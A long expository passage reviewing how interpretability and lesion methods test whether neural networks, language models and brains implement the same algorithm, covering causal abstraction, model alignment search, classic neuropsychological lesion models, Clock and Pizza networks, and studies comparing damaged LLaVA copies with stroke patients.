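Program B has no variable for a + b, but it holds a and b. Since a map can assign a group of parts to one variable, we could let B's pair (a, b) stand for A's a + b. If we put the pair (4, 5) from the other run into the run on (1, 2, 3), B adds 5 and 3 to get 8, then adds 4 to get 12. A also gives 12 when its a + b is changed to 9. The outputs match for any numbers, because a + (b + c) always equals (a + b) + c. So B passes the test for A even though it never adds a to b, because we did that addition when we wrote the map.

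The rule against overlapping groups gives some protection, since a and b already stand for A's inputs. But layered networks often pass copies of their input forward, and a copy of a and b can stand for a + b. Protection is better when B discards inputs it has already used. Once B has computed b + c and discarded b and c, it holds only a and b + c. It then holds 1 and 5 on both (1, 2, 3) and (1, 3, 2), although a + b is 3 in the first case and 4 in the second, so no map can recover a + b from that state.

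The philosophers Hilary Putnam and John Searle raised a version of this problem decades ago. They argued that if any mapping between physical and computational states is allowed, we learn almost nothing about an object from the fact that it implements a computation. David Chalmers replied that the object's parts must also have the right causal relations to each other. Causal abstraction includes this requirement, but that doesn't fully solve the problem.

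Sutter, Minder and colleagues (2025), in *The Non-Linear Representation Dilemma*, prove that if the map can be as complicated as we like, any network that solves a task implements every algorithm for that task. The theorem needs a few further assumptions:

- The possible inputs can be listed, as strings of text can.
- Every layer retains all the information in the input.
- In every layer, some state leads to each possible output.
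- The network is big enough for the algorithm's steps to fit into it in the right order.

In the addition example, B's pair (a, b) provided the retained information. If a layer still determines the whole input, a map can compute from it anything the algorithm would have computed by that point. And if every output can be reached from some state, the map can turn a swapped value into a state that gives the required answer. The assumption about retained information is plausible, since Sutter and colleagues show that transformers with random starting weights satisfy it almost surely if rounding is ignored.

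Sutter and colleagues also tried to find such maps in practice. The standard method, distributed alignment search, leaves the network unchanged and trains the map until swaps have the effects that the algorithm predicts. They applied it to Pythia, a family of small language models, on sentences in which Juana and Kristi find a mango and Kristi gives it to someone. The next word should be "Juana". The candidate algorithm has one intermediate variable, which records whether the giver was mentioned first or second. The algorithm then outputs the other name.

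With a flexible non-linear map, the swaps had the predicted effects almost every time, even in models with random weights. Those models can't do the task, so they hadn't learned whatever tracked the giver of the mango. With linear maps, which can only rotate the space of activations, the score rose roughly in step with the model's own ability and was close to perfect only in a fully trained model. This seems to favour linear maps. Sutter and colleagues share that intuition but say they can't justify it formally.

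Their searches for a map sometimes failed. On the task with two pairs, one candidate algorithm copied the first object and worked out the answer from there, and no map they tried got it above about 50 percent. They attributed this to maps that weren't powerful enough. So a map can be hard to find even though the theorem guarantees that one exists.

### How many explanations fit

A test can also pass too many algorithms when the maps are simple. Méloux, Portet and colleagues (2025), in *Everything, Everywhere, All at Once*, made networks small enough to check a great many of the possible explanations. One network had two hidden layers of three units and computed "exclusive or", which is true when exactly one of two inputs is true. Several combinations of simpler logical steps give this result. For example, an algorithm can check that at least one input is true and that not both are, or it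 can check separately for "only the first" and "only the second".

Méloux and colleagues tested two candidate algorithms against every group of units and found 159 assignments that passed perfectly, including some for each algorithm. They also found 85 parts of the network that could perform the whole task alone. Each part had, on average, more than 500 consistent interpretations of what its units computed.

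The problem was worse in larger networks. As the hidden layers grew from two units to five, the median number of perfect assignments rose from 8 to 3,700, and the median number of readings rose from 38 to 910,000. Fewer than 2 percent of the networks had exactly one perfect assignment.

One result gives some support to the idea that hard tasks force systems into similar solutions. The number of explanations fell as the networks had to compute more logical functions at once, though only up to about four functions. Language is far more demanding, but nobody can count the explanations for a network large enough to handle it. Méloux and colleagues say that those who expect the problem to vanish at larger scales need to show that it does.

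They also ask whether it matters that a network can pass the test for many incompatible explanations. Physicists have two formulations of classical mechanics that describe the world differently but make the same predictions, and they use whichever is convenient. An engineer who wants to control a network can likewise accept any explanation that makes control possible. But the number of explanations matters when comparing language models with brains. If a language model passes the test for hundreds of incompatible explanations, finding that a brain passes for one of them is weak evidence that the two work alike, because the brain might fail for all the others.

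### Restricting the map and testing new inputs

The obvious remedy is to limit the maps. For Geiger and colleagues, a system implements an algorithm only relative to a stated class of maps, so the verdict depends heavily on which class is chosen. The strictest class, which requires each variable to correspond to its own unit or group of units, rules out too much. When a network learned the task with two pairs by ordinary training, the training spread each variable over many units, and researchers couldn't find the algorithm in any group of them. They did find it after rotating the space of activations, which is a fairly modest step.

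But rotation doesn't solve the addition example. Since a + b is a linear function of (a, b), we can still find A inside B with a linear map. If we required each variable to be a single stored number, B would correctly fail the test for A, but so would the trained network, even though it seems to have learned the algorithm.

Linear maps can also find variables that a model doesn't use. In *Parasite Features*, Sutter, Yao and colleagues (2026) searched a small language model for a rule that English doesn't have, in which a masculine subject takes a singular verb and a feminine subject a plural one, so that "the woman next to the counter" would go with "are". Their map found this rule by joining two directions in the model's activations, one that distinguished men from women and another that pushed the verb towards singular or plural. Swapping the subject's gender therefore changed the verb,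 although the model itself doesn't connect gender to verb number.

A more worrying case involves a variable that researchers had seriously proposed. The 8-billion-weight version of Llama 3.1 adds two-digit numbers correctly about 99 percent of the time, and it might do so by carrying a one. Adding 27 + 64 requires a carry but adding 18 + 11 doesn't, so swapping the carry variable from the second sum into the first should change the answer from 91 to 81. Sutter, Yao and colleagues found a map, slightly more flexible than a rotation, that did this well. Then they ablated the two dimensions it used. Accuracy fell from 99.1 to 98.8 percent, about the same as after ablating two random dimensions. Networks can sometimes compensate for a missing part, so the model may still have used those dimensions, but it would be odd for addition to depend on a carry variable whose removal barely affects accuracy.

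So a lesion can reveal a mistake that interchange interventions miss. It wouldn't reveal the one about B, because B needs a and b to answer correctly. The explanation in terms of A leaves out b + c, and swapping that value changes the output to 13. Méloux and colleagues suggest requiring a causal justification for whatever an explanation leaves out, which would expose this omission. But the rule would have to distinguish a detail that an explanation skips from a step that it gets wrong, because the network that Geiger and colleagues built by hand also has four units that correspond to nothing in the algorithm, and its answers depend on them.

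Another reply is to test the map on inputs that weren't used to find it. When Sutter, Minder and colleagues trained their map on sentences with one set of names and tested it on another, it mostly failed, as one would expect if the map had memorised how to produce the right answers. Geiger and colleagues treat generalisation as the main difference between an implementation that explains something and one that merely exists. A child who solves the task with shapes and faces by comparing the pairs should also be able to solve it with arrows, as long as they can tell up from down. If we can find an algorithm only through a contrived map, we have no reason to expect similar success on new inputs.

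Ordinary new inputs still don't help distinguish A from B, since the map from (a, b) to a + b works for all numbers. Inputs that exceed the programs' limits might. Suppose both programs store any number above 10 as 10. On (6, 7, −5), A's intermediate result is 10 instead of 13, and its final answer is 5. B's intermediate result is 2, and its final answer is 8. Anyone who had concluded from small numbers that B runs A's algorithm would wrongly predict that B's answer is 5.

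### Moving activity between two networks

All these tests need a candidate algorithm. *Model Alignment Search* (Grant, 2025) instead compares two networks directly, by moving activity from one into the other and observing how the recipient behaves. For each network, the method learns a rotation that separates the activity that matters for behaviour from the rest. It takes the part that matters from one network while that network processes one input, puts it into the other network while that one processes a different input, reverses the rotation and lets the recipient continue. If the transfer works, the recipient then behaves as the donor would have.

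The method trains on transfers in both directions and on swaps within each network, and its score is its accuracy in the worst direction. This makes it stricter than model stitching, an older method that learns a one-way translation from one network to another. That translation can draw on activity that the donor network doesn't use, and it succeeds if it finds a single adequate state for each response. In Grant's tests on networks that count, stitching worked almost perfectly through only two dimensions, while the two-way method needed about four.

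The counting task shows that the method can detect a difference in algorithm that behaviour and correlations miss. A network reads up to 20 tokens, then a signal, and has to produce the same number of tokens in reply. Grant trained transformers and recurrent networks, which read one token at a time and carry a running state, until both were right more than 99.99 percent of the time. Activity transferred well between recurrent networks that had started from different random weights. It transferred poorly between recurrent networks and transformers, although their internal states looked fairly similar on two standard measures of correlation. The reason, found in earlier work, is that the recurrent networks keep a running count, whereas the transformers work the number out again from the tokens at every step.

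A good score still wouldn't prove that two systems take the same steps. After their first addition, program A holds a + b and c, while program B holds a and b + c. Each program's output now depends only on the total of its two numbers. If we transfer that total from A's run on (4, 5, 7) into B's run on (1, 2, 3), B outputs 16, as A would have. The reverse transfer works too, so A and B would get a perfect score. To tell them apart, we would have to transfer a + b alone, and B holds nothing that corresponds to it at that point. Grant's method can target particular variables like this, but only if the researcher has some idea of what they are, which again requires a candidate algorithm.

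### What the same test would need in a brain

Researchers can record from a brain far more easily than they can write a chosen state into it. Grant therefore developed a variant of the method for systems that can be recorded but not changed. Suppose a transfer should leave such a system with a count of seven. The variant searches the recordings for a moment when the count was seven and trains the map to produce a similar state. Grant tested it on two networks, without changing the states of one of them during training, and it did better than stitching.

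The test was possible only because the second network wasn't really off limits, so Grant could intervene on it afterwards to check whether the map was right. Grant acknowledges that the same check in a brain still requires stimulation, for example by optogenetics, which uses light to control genetically modified neurons. The variant could reduce the amount of stimulation an experiment needs but not eliminate it.

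In a full test for language, a person might hear "The key to the cabinet". Researchers would replace only the part of the person's brain activity that carries the subject's number, using the corresponding activity from when the same person heard "The keys to the cabinet". The person should then continue with "are". Replacement activity from a language model should have the same effect, and so should activity from the brain when put into the model. These results should also hold for nouns not used to build the map.

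Running this test on a brain would require recordings detailed enough to separate the subject's grammatical number from everything else in the sentence, and a way to write a chosen pattern into the same neurons within a fraction of a second. The current that surgeons apply to exposed cortex is too imprecise for this because it drives a whole patch of tissue at once. Optogenetics is more selective, but the animals in which researchers routinely use it don't have language.

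The transfer from brain to model is feasible now because it needs only brain recordings. Sexton and Love, whom Grant cites, did something similar for vision in 2022 by feeding transformed brain recordings into a trained vision network. For language, one could translate brain activity recorded during "The keys to the cabinet", insert it into a model processing "The key to the cabinet", and check whether the model predicts "are". But this would be stitching, and it would have the same weakness as stitching between networks. A positive result would show that the recordings contain the subject's number in a form the map can translate, but the brain might still not use that activity to choose the verb.

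## Lesion experiments on systems whose workings are known

Lesions are much easier to make than the precise transfers of activity that a full test would need. Researchers can find out how much lesions reveal by damaging a system they already understand and checking whether the results show how it was designed.

### A chip with one broken transistor

Jonas and Kording (2017), in *Could a Neuroscientist Understand a Microprocessor?*, ran lesion experiments on a simulated MOS 6502, a processor found in several early home computers and games consoles. Engineers had photographed the chip under a microscope and worked out its wiring in enough detail to run the original games in simulation. For each of three games, Donkey Kong, Space Invaders and Pitfall, Jonas and Kording broke the 3,510 transistors one at a time by holding each permanently on. They counted a loss of function if the chip no longer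 drew the first frame of the game.

When Jonas and Kording simulated a microprocessor running three video games, disabling any one of 1,560 transistors stopped all three. Another 200 each stopped two games, 186 stopped only one, and the rest made no difference. A similar result in a brain would look like evidence of specialisation, just as a researcher might conclude that one of the 186 transistors was specific to Donkey Kong. Jonas and Kording call this kind of finding "grossly misleading".

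The chip runs a game by fetching the game's instructions from memory and carrying them out one at a time. Its transistors form simple circuits, such as adders, that any program can use, so no part of the chip is specific to Donkey Kong. Suppose one transistor helps to carry a one from the third binary digit to the fourth. If Donkey Kong needs that carry while it starts up and the other two games don't, breaking the transistor will stop only Donkey Kong, even though a fourth game might need it too.

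The lesions did correctly identify the transistors that each game needs to start. Damage to larger parts can also show roughly where a function is located. In *The tale of the neuroscientists and the computer*, a thought experiment from 2014, a neuropsychologist collects a hundred computers that have been hit with a hammer and finds that the ones with display problems all have damage to the video card. This finding is correct and would help with repairs, but it doesn't explain how a video card produces a picture.

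Unlike microprocessors, brains have noisy neurons and adapt to damage, and their areas may be more specialised than transistors. Jonas and Kording accept that we should be careful about generalising from chips to brains, but they see little reason to expect the same methods to work better on the brain, which is more complicated. They think lesions would have been more informative if they had controlled which instruction the chip was carrying out. Knowing that processors contain adders would also have helped, because they could then have looked for one.

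### From a deficit to the normal system

Cognitive neuropsychologists study brain damage mainly to learn about the undamaged mind. Shelton and Caramazza say we should prefer a theory that explains both normal performance and the ways it breaks down. In the 1980s Alfonso Caramazza set out the assumptions this approach requires. Damage must be able to impair one part of the system and spare others. The patient's behaviour must come from the normal system with something missing or impaired, not from new machinery developed since the damage. Healthy people must also share the same basic system, or findings from one patient would not apply to anyone else. Caramazza opposed averaging over groups of patients, because people with the same diagnosis may have damage to different components.

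The microprocessor meets these conditions better than any patient could. Every copy has the same design, each lesion affects a single transistor, and the chip never adapts. The lesions still didn't reveal the design, so meeting the conditions isn't enough to show how a system works. A damaged language model doesn't adapt either, unless someone trains it further, but a stroke survivor has usually had months to adapt. So even a model that ran the brain's algorithm might make different errors from the patient.

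In 1994 the neuropsychologist Martha Farah criticised another assumption, which she called locality: that undamaged parts carry on working as they did before. This is doubtful in any system whose parts constantly influence each other. One of her examples was a network that she and James McClelland had published in 1991. Some patients lose much of their knowledge of living things but still know about tools and furniture, as if the brain stored the two separately. The network had one group of units for what things look like and another for what they do. Knowledge of living things relied more on the visual units, so damaging those units affected it most. The network also lost knowledge of what living things do, because the units for function, although intact, had relied on support from the visual units. Anyone who assumed locality would have wrongly inferred that the network had a separate store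 of knowledge about living things and that this store was damaged.

Farah wanted to keep using lesion evidence. She recommended building explicit networks, damaging them and comparing the results with data from patients, which is essentially what researchers now do with language models.

### Networks that misread words

An influential early match of this kind involved deep dyslexia, a reading disorder that follows brain damage. People with deep dyslexia misread words as others with related meanings, such as "ocean" for RIVER, and nearly all of them also make visual errors, such as "sandals" for SCANDAL. Plaut and Shallice (1993) point out in *Deep Dyslexia* that psychologists, who drew reading as a diagram of boxes and arrows, could explain each symptom by damage to a different box or arrow but couldn't explain why the symptoms nearly always came together.

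Hinton and Shallice (1991), in *Lesioning an 'attractor' network*, trained a small network to map a word's spelling to its meaning. It learned 40 words of three or four letters, eight in each of five categories, such as animals and foods. Activity passed from 28 letter units through 40 intermediate units to 68 meaning units, each standing for a feature such as "has legs" or "found on farms". Another 60 "clean-up" units received activity from the meaning units and sent activity back. The network had a quarter of the possible connections between layers, about 3,300 in all.

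The clean-up loop gradually turns a rough pattern of features into the exact meaning of a word. Modellers call such a meaning an attractor, because nearby patterns move towards it. CAT looks like COT, so the two words initially produce similar patterns in the meaning units. CAT is also close in meaning to "dog". If damage shifts the starting pattern or the boundary between attractors, a network shown CAT can settle on "cot" or "dog" instead. A single lesion can therefore cause both visual and semantic errors.

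Hinton and Shallice removed random units or connections, or added noise to the weights, and tested all 40 words on ten versions of each lesion. They counted an answer only if the pattern was close to a known meaning and clearly closer to it than to any other, and otherwise scored an omission. Errors could resemble those of patients by chance, since 36 percent of all pairs of words shared a letter and 18 percent shared a category. Lesions everywhere except the connections running into the clean-up units still produced visual, semantic and mixed errors at above-chance rates.

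Mixed errors, such as "rat" for CAT, needed a separate check, because some visual errors will be related in meaning by accident, and the reverse. If V is the number of purely visual errors and S the number of purely semantic ones, the number of mixed errors expected by accident is

V × 0.18/0.82 + S × 0.36/0.64.

Ten of each would give about eight mixed errors. All but one type of lesion produced more mixed errors than the formula predicted, and so did two patients whose data researchers had checked in the same way.

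The match in errors was good, but it was weak evidence of where the damage was. Hinton and Shallice found the characteristic mixture of visual and semantic errors after damage to virtually any part of the network. Visual errors were more common after lesions near the letter units, and semantic errors after lesions near the meaning units, but even damage confined to the clean-up system caused visual errors at above-chance rates.

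Omissions were also misleading, because the network could keep much of a word's meaning and still give no answer. When Hinton and Shallice removed all the connections from the meaning units to the clean-up units, the network named 40 percent of the words correctly and gave no answer for the rest. But in 92 percent of those omissions, the pattern on the meaning units was closest to the right category, compared with 20 percent expected by chance.

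Hinton and Shallice also cut the connections in the other direction, from the clean-up units back to the meaning units. The network then got 75 percent of the foods right, but no more than 34 percent of any other category. In a patient, this would look like evidence that the brain handles foods separately. When they trained a second copy of the network from different random starting weights and made the same lesion, the effect did not appear. The two copies had the same architecture, task and training, so a difference in lesion effects doesn't necessarily mean a difference in design. A researcher who had lesioned only the first copy might also have matched it to a patient who could still read the names of foods.

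Plaut and Shallice then changed the architecture and the learning procedure, and added a stage that turned meanings into speech sounds. They traced the match with patients to four properties:

- spellings and meanings spread over many units
- learning by gradual adjustment of the weights
- attractors for word meanings
- richer meanings for concrete words than for abstract ones

The first three are common to a large class of networks, so the match is some evidence that human reading belongs to that class, but it doesn't show which member it is. The network has a unit for "found on farms", and nobody thinks the brain does, so the network and the patients certainly differ at that level of detail, yet they make similar errors.

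Healthy people also make both visual and semantic errors when they try to recognise degraded words, and *Attractor dynamics in word recognition* reports that a network of this type makes the same mixture of errors when its input is degraded as when it is lesioned. This makes the wider claim more convincing, because the explanation covers two kinds of perturbation instead of a single syndrome. But it also means that we can't tell from the errors whether the network has a lesion or a degraded input.

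### Opposite deficits without separate modules

Neuropsychologists usually give more weight to a double dissociation than to a single one. In a double dissociation, one patient is impaired on task A but largely unimpaired on task B, and another patient shows the reverse. The first patient's results alone could be explained by A being harder than B. The second patient's results rule out that explanation, so many researchers have inferred that A and B depend on separate components, or modules.

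Most people with deep dyslexia read concrete words better than abstract ones, but one known patient, CAV, read abstract words better. In *Double dissociation without modularity* (1995), Plaut produced both patterns in one network that had no module for either kind of word. *Commentary on Thomas* explains that the concrete words had more meaning features, so they made better use of the recurrent connections that clean up a meaning. The abstract words depended more on the feed-forward connections from spelling to meaning. Lesions of the feed-forward connections therefore mostly impaired abstract words, and lesions of the recurrent connections mostly impaired concrete ones.

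The double dissociation did reflect a real division in the network between two sets of connections with different functions. But it would be wrong to name each set after the kind of word that damage to it usually impaired, because both kinds of word used both sets, just as all three games used the same chip. A random lesion of either set also sometimes produced the opposite deficit. The classical argument requires only one patient of each kind, and that patient could be one of these exceptions.

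*Why Double Dissociations Don't Mean Much* presents a network with a single route and a single mechanism, in which chance produces apparent double dissociations at the two ends of a bell curve. Suppose we damage such a network at random 1,000 times and record how much better it does on A than on B. If the differences follow a normal distribution centred on zero, about 23 lesions will favour A by more than two standard deviations, and another 23 will favour B by as much. Published patients are especially likely to come from the ends of the curve, because researchers write up unusual deficits. A larger network might average out some of this variation, and *Double Dissociation in Artificial Neural Networks* examines how results from small damaged networks would scale up. Chance may therefore be less of a problem in a brain or a large language model.

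Double dissociations can also mislead when a system does have modules. *Double Dissociation and Isolable Cognitive Processes* describes systematic lesions of a simple electrical system and argues that double dissociations in a modular system typically won't reveal what its modules are. Chater concludes that double dissociation isn't a generally reliable way to uncover cognitive structure, and that each case has to be judged alongside other evidence. In some cases the evidence is strong. For example, people with phonological dyslexia can read most familiar words but have trouble with invented ones, and this single dissociation is a serious problem for some network models of reading.

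### Fitting a naming model to patients

The closest precedent for matching language models to stroke survivors is a naming model from the 1990s. In *Lexical Access in Aphasic and Nonaphasic Speakers*, Dell and colleagues (1997) fitted a damaged model to the error profiles of 21 individual patients, not just to a syndrome.

The model has units for features of meaning, for words and for speech sounds. At each time step a unit keeps part of its activation, receives some from its neighbours and picks up random noise:

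new activation = (1 − q) × old activation + p × (sum of neighbours' activations) + noise

Here p is the strength of the connections and q is the rate of decay. To name a cat, the program activates the features of "cat" and lets activation spread for eight steps. It selects the most active word, boosts its activation and lets activation spread for another eight steps. It then selects the most active first consonant, vowel and last consonant. Selecting the wrong word can produce "dog", and selecting a wrong consonant can produce "dat".

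The model is called interactive because its connections run both ways. Before the program selects a word, the sounds of "cat" send activation back to every word that shares them. "Rat" receives activation from both the sounds and the features it shares with "cat", which would explain why speakers make more mixed errors than chance predicts.

The network had only six words, each with ten features, and words related in meaning shared three of them. Dell and colleagues chose the words so that random output would produce roughly the same errors as random English sounds. The table compares those errors with the answers of healthy speakers and with the output of a version of the model fitted to those answers. The figures come from Ruml, Caramazza and colleagues (2003), in *Interactivity and Continuity in Normal and Aphasic Language Production*, and leave out silences and descriptions, which the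 model couldn't produce.

| Response (percent) | Healthy speakers | Fitted model | Random English sounds |
|---|---|---|---|
| Correct | 97.6 | 97.5 | 0 |
| Semantic error | 1.2 | 1.6 | 1 |
| Formal error | 0.06 | 0 | 9 |
| Mixed error | 0.9 | 0.9 | 0.4 |
| Unrelated error | 0.3 | 0 | 10 |
| Nonword | 0.05 | 0.03 | 80 |

To simulate aphasia, Dell and colleagues changed p and q throughout the network and looked for the pair of values that best reproduced each patient's profile. They concluded from the fits that naming is interactive, that the damage in fluent aphasia affects every level of the system, and that error profiles move from the normal pattern towards the random one as aphasia gets worse.

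In *An evaluation of a computational model of lexical access* (2000), Ruml and Caramazza found that the model fitted the data poorly and that an automatic search for better values of p and q improved the fit. They also argued that the three conclusions wouldn't follow even if the model were accurate. Dell and colleagues (2000) replied in *The role of computational models in neuropsychological investigations of language* that this analysis was "completely at odds with current practice" in the use of psychological models. They retested their original claims with the critics' parameter values and reported that every claim held up.

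The two sides may have disagreed partly because they meant different things by "fit". In the table, the fitted model is typically within about 0.2 percentage points of the healthy speakers. Yet a chi-squared test rejects it decisively, because with more than 10,000 responses even small differences are unlikely to be chance. For example, the speakers made 28 unrelated errors and the model made none. A modeller checking whether a theory gives roughly the right pattern would accept this fit, while a statistician testing whether the responses could have come from the model would reject it.

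The objection about what follows from a fit is harder to answer. Ruml and colleagues built a 24-word Italian version of the model and tested it on 50 Italian patients. By then Dell and Foygel had published a revised version, in which damage could weaken the connections between meanings and words separately from those between words and sounds. Ruml and colleagues found that each version they tested missed important features of the Italian data. The revised version fitted just as well when they removed its feedback, so the profiles couldn't show whether sounds influence the choice of word, which was one of the main questions the model was meant to answer. The excess of mixed errors doesn't show this either, because attractor networks also produce it.

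The profiles also depended on the scoring rules. Under Dell's criteria, an Italian error could easily count as similar in sound, because Italian has few vowels and most of its words are long. Scoring the same answers from the healthy Italian speakers by Dell's criteria instead of a stricter rule lowered semantic errors from 1.0 to 0.3 percent and raised mixed errors from 0.9 to 1.6 percent.

Fitting the model to patients did lead to some progress. Many patients didn't move towards random output as they got worse. Some made many semantic errors and few others. Damage spread evenly through the network couldn't reproduce this pattern, so researchers dropped the assumption that damage was even. Accounting for omissions also improved the model. Half the Italian patients gave silences, descriptions or other unscorable answers to more than 10 percent of the pictures. *Models of Errors of Omission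 in Aphasic Naming* (Dell, Lawler and colleagues, 2004) compared five models on 14 patients who often failed to answer. The best models combined the revised damage assumption from Dell's side with a treatment of omissions from Ruml's. In *Word Production*, Dell's side defends this kind of work in general, arguing that a model that explains both correct speech and errors, before and after damage, shows concretely how errors reflect the normal system.

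The argument over fits resumed in 2015, after a new model with an added auditory–motor component fitted some patients' data better than Foygel and Dell's model. Goldrick (2015), in *Integrating SLAM with existing evidence*, argued that the new model fitted better largely because it approximated an existing theory with two stages of sound processing. If so, the better fit was evidence for a mechanism that the new model didn't contain.

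In the studies that match LLaVA to stroke patients, the layer and the amount of noise correspond to p and q. Ruml and colleagues could remove the feedback from Dell's model and refit it because every step of the model was written down. No one has a comparable list of the steps by which LLaVA names a picture, so critics can't remove a step and see whether the match remains.

### Two ways to add on a clock

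Small trained networks offer a better chance of success because researchers can work out their algorithms from the weights and then check which experiments would have found them. A popular task is modular addition, the arithmetic of a clock face, where 8 + 6 = 2. Neel Nanda and colleagues had found that networks trained on this task use a method now called the Clock. In *The Clock and the Pizza* (2023), Ziqian Zhong and colleagues showed that very similar networks often learn a different method, the Pizza.

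Both methods place the numbers around a circle. The Clock adds their angles. On a twelve-hour face, 8 is at 240 degrees and 6 is at 180. The sum is 420 degrees, which is one full turn plus 60 degrees, the position of 2. To add angles, the network has to multiply coordinates, using the identity cos(a + b) = cos a cos b − sin a sin b.

The Pizza takes the midpoint between the two numbers. The midpoint of 8 and 6, which add up to 2, lies in the direction of 7. The midpoint of 11 and 3, which also add up to 2, lies in the direction of 1. Every pair that adds up to 2 has its midpoint on the line from 1 to 7. Every other sum has its own line, and the lines cut the circle into slices. The network has to treat opposite ends of a line alike, and can do so with absolute values instead of multiplication.

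The Pizza works poorly for numbers opposite each other on the circle, such as 8 and 2, because their midpoint is the centre, which lies on every line. Networks get round this by running several imperfect copies of the Pizza at once, each with the numbers in a different order around its circle, so a pair that is opposite on one circle may not be opposite on another.

Both kinds of network can give the right answers, so accuracy doesn't distinguish them. Zhong and colleagues distinguished them with two other tests. One measures how strongly the network favours the correct answer for different pairs of numbers. A Pizza network favours it less strongly when the two numbers are far apart on its circles, but for a Clock network the distance hardly matters. Pylyshyn looked for the same kind of pattern across inputs, but in reaction times.

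The other test measures how much the output changes after a very small nudge to the network's representation of either number. The Pizza uses only the sum of the two representations, so the same nudge has the same effect on either. In the Clock, the effect of nudging one number depends on the other. For 8 and 6, a slight change in the height of the point for 8 alters cos(a + b) twice as much as the same change for 6, because cos(a + b) includes the product of the two heights and 6 is twice as far below the centre as 8. Unlike the transistor lesions, this perturbation was chosen because the two algorithms should respond to it differently.

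The method a network learned depended on its width and on how strongly it used attention, and small changes in these could switch it abruptly from one method to the other. Two networks can therefore learn different procedures even when they share a task, a training method and almost the same architecture. This counts against a simple version of the view that systems with the same task must arrive at the same solution, although addition is a much easier task than language.

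*Uncovering a Universal Abstract Algorithm for Modular Addition in Neural Networks* (2025) complicates the contrast by arguing that both kinds of network carry out an approximate form of the Chinese remainder theorem. In its exact form, the theorem lets us recover a number from its remainders. If a number below 15 leaves 2 when divided by 3 and 3 when divided by 5, it must be 8. The networks do something similar with groups of units. In one Pizza network that adds modulo 59, a unit in one group that responds strongly to a number also responds strongly to the numbers four above and four below it. Each group narrows the answer to a spaced-out set of candidates, and the groups together pick one. The Clock network the paper examines works the same way.

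So the two networks run the same algorithm if we describe it as combining approximate remainders, but different algorithms if we describe how each group of units handles its circle. The coarser description covers more networks, but we can't use it to predict that one network's output will be less confident when the numbers are far apart on its circles, or that the same small change to either number will have the same effect.

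## Naming and sentence-completion errors in damaged models and stroke patients

Zhong and colleagues could tell the Clock from the Pizza because researchers had already worked out both methods from the weights of small networks. Nobody has done that for picture naming in a model as large as LLaVA, but the researchers who damage it have a lot of human data. The University of South Carolina has a database of 410 people with lasting aphasia after a stroke, and two 2026 studies from there compare these patients with damaged copies of LLaVA. One uses the model's errors to predict where a patient who made the same errors would have brain damage. The other searches for a damaged copy of LLaVA that fits each patient.

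### From error profile to brain lesion

Despite its name, Fridriksson and colleagues' Brain-LLM Unified Model is a procedure for turning an error profile into a predicted brain lesion.

The first stage involves only patients. Many of the 410 records lacked transcribed errors or good enough lesion data, which left 214 people for picture naming and 184 for sentence completion. A neurologist had outlined each person's dead tissue on a brain scan. Fridriksson and colleagues took 24 regions of the left hemisphere with known links to language and calculated how much of each region the stroke had destroyed. For each region, they then fitted a linear regression to the patients' error profiles:

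predicted damage = a + b₁ × (share of semantic errors) + b₂ × (share of phonemic errors) + …

The formula has a term for each type of response, and every region has its own values of a and b. To test the regressions, they left out one patient at a time, fitted the formula to the others and predicted the missing patient's damage. The best result for naming was an R² of 0.26, in a fibre bundle that connects the front and back of the brain. The best result for sentence completion was 0.21, and the second best was only 0.15. Fridriksson and colleagues call this "moderate-to-high accuracy", but even in the best region, the error profile left about three quarters of the variation in damage unexplained by the regression.

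In the second stage, Fridriksson and colleagues damaged the model by adding noise to one layer at a time. They varied the layer, the share of units affected (10 to 90 percent) and the noise level σ (0 to 1.9). This gave 7,200 settings, although the 360 with a σ of zero did no damage. The damaged copies named the drawings from the Philadelphia Naming Test and completed ten short items from the Western Aphasia Battery, a standard clinical examination. Each of these items calls for a missing word or a one-word reply. The researchers then discarded profiles with almost no errors, more than 95 percent no response, or nearly all the errors in one category. This left 1,987 settings for naming and 2,228 for sentence completion.

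In the third stage, they put each of the model's error profiles into the regressions fitted to patients to predict the amount of damage in each of the 24 regions. To check the prediction, they found the five patients with the most similar error profiles, averaged those patients' real lesions, and correlated the average with the prediction across the regions. They compared this correlation with those from random groups of five patients.

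Patients chosen for their similar errors fitted the prediction better than patients chosen at random in 67.1 percent of the naming settings and 68.3 percent of the sentence-completion settings. Chance would give about 50 percent. The average gain in correlation was small, at 0.013 for naming and 0.071 for sentence completion. The median gain for naming was 0.073, so the correlation must have fallen well below the random baseline in some naming settings.

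The p-values look far more impressive, but they are not entirely consistent. For sentence completion, the abstract gives a p-value below 10⁻⁶¹ and the results section gives 1.25 × 10⁻⁶⁸. For naming, both give around 10⁻²³ or 10⁻²⁴, but a binomial test of 1,333 successes in 1,987 attempts against an even chance gives about 10⁻⁵³. None of these figures means much, because the test treats the settings as independent, and neighbouring settings often produce nearly the same errors. The settings also all come from one model and one group of patients, so testing many of them reveals little about other models or patients.

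### What the comparison tested

The validation does not depend on which layer was damaged. The regressions predict the brain lesion from the error profile alone, so damage to layer 5 and damage to layer 35 would lead to the same prediction if they produced the same errors. An invented profile with those errors would also lead to the same prediction.

Suppose that patients who make more semantic errors tend to have more damage in the temporal lobe. The regression will then predict a lot of temporal damage for a profile with 40 percent semantic errors. The five most similar patients also make about 40 percent semantic errors, so they will tend to have a lot of temporal damage too. The predicted and real lesions will agree because of how errors relate to lesions in people, whether the 40 percent came from LLaVA, another patient or a random number generator. Agreement is also slightly easier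 to get because the final regressions were fitted to all the patients, including the five used for the check.

Synthetic profiles would therefore probably pass the test too, if they fell within the range of real patients. Fridriksson and colleagues compared similar patients with random patients, but random profiles would be a more useful control. One could draw these from the human range, or make them by swapping the error-type labels in LLaVA's profiles, and run them through the same procedure. If they also beat the baseline about 67 percent of the time, we could not learn anything about LLaVA from its result.

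Fridriksson and colleagues argue that if the model's errors were arbitrary, the projection would fail or give anatomically vague predictions. This is a fair argument for error profiles unlike any patient's, since the regression would have to extrapolate and even the five nearest patients wouldn't be very similar. The result suggests that many of the damaged copies had roughly humanlike profiles. But one can learn that by comparing the profiles directly, without brain scans, and the researchers had already discarded many of the least humanlike profiles.

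The same problem affects their most striking anatomical result. Many neuroscientists divide language processing into a ventral stream, which runs through the lower temporal lobe and mainly handles meaning, and a dorsal stream above it, which mainly handles speech sounds. Fridriksson and colleagues compared the 200 settings that produced the most semantic errors with the 200 that produced the most phonemic errors, and the predicted lesions were more ventral for the semantic group in both tasks. However, this result follows almost directly from how the regression works. If semantic errors go with ventral damage in patients, the regression gives those errors larger weights in ventral regions, so any profile with more of them will get a more ventral prediction, other things being equal. The researchers acknowledge that the model's apparent anatomy may come from the patient data in this way.

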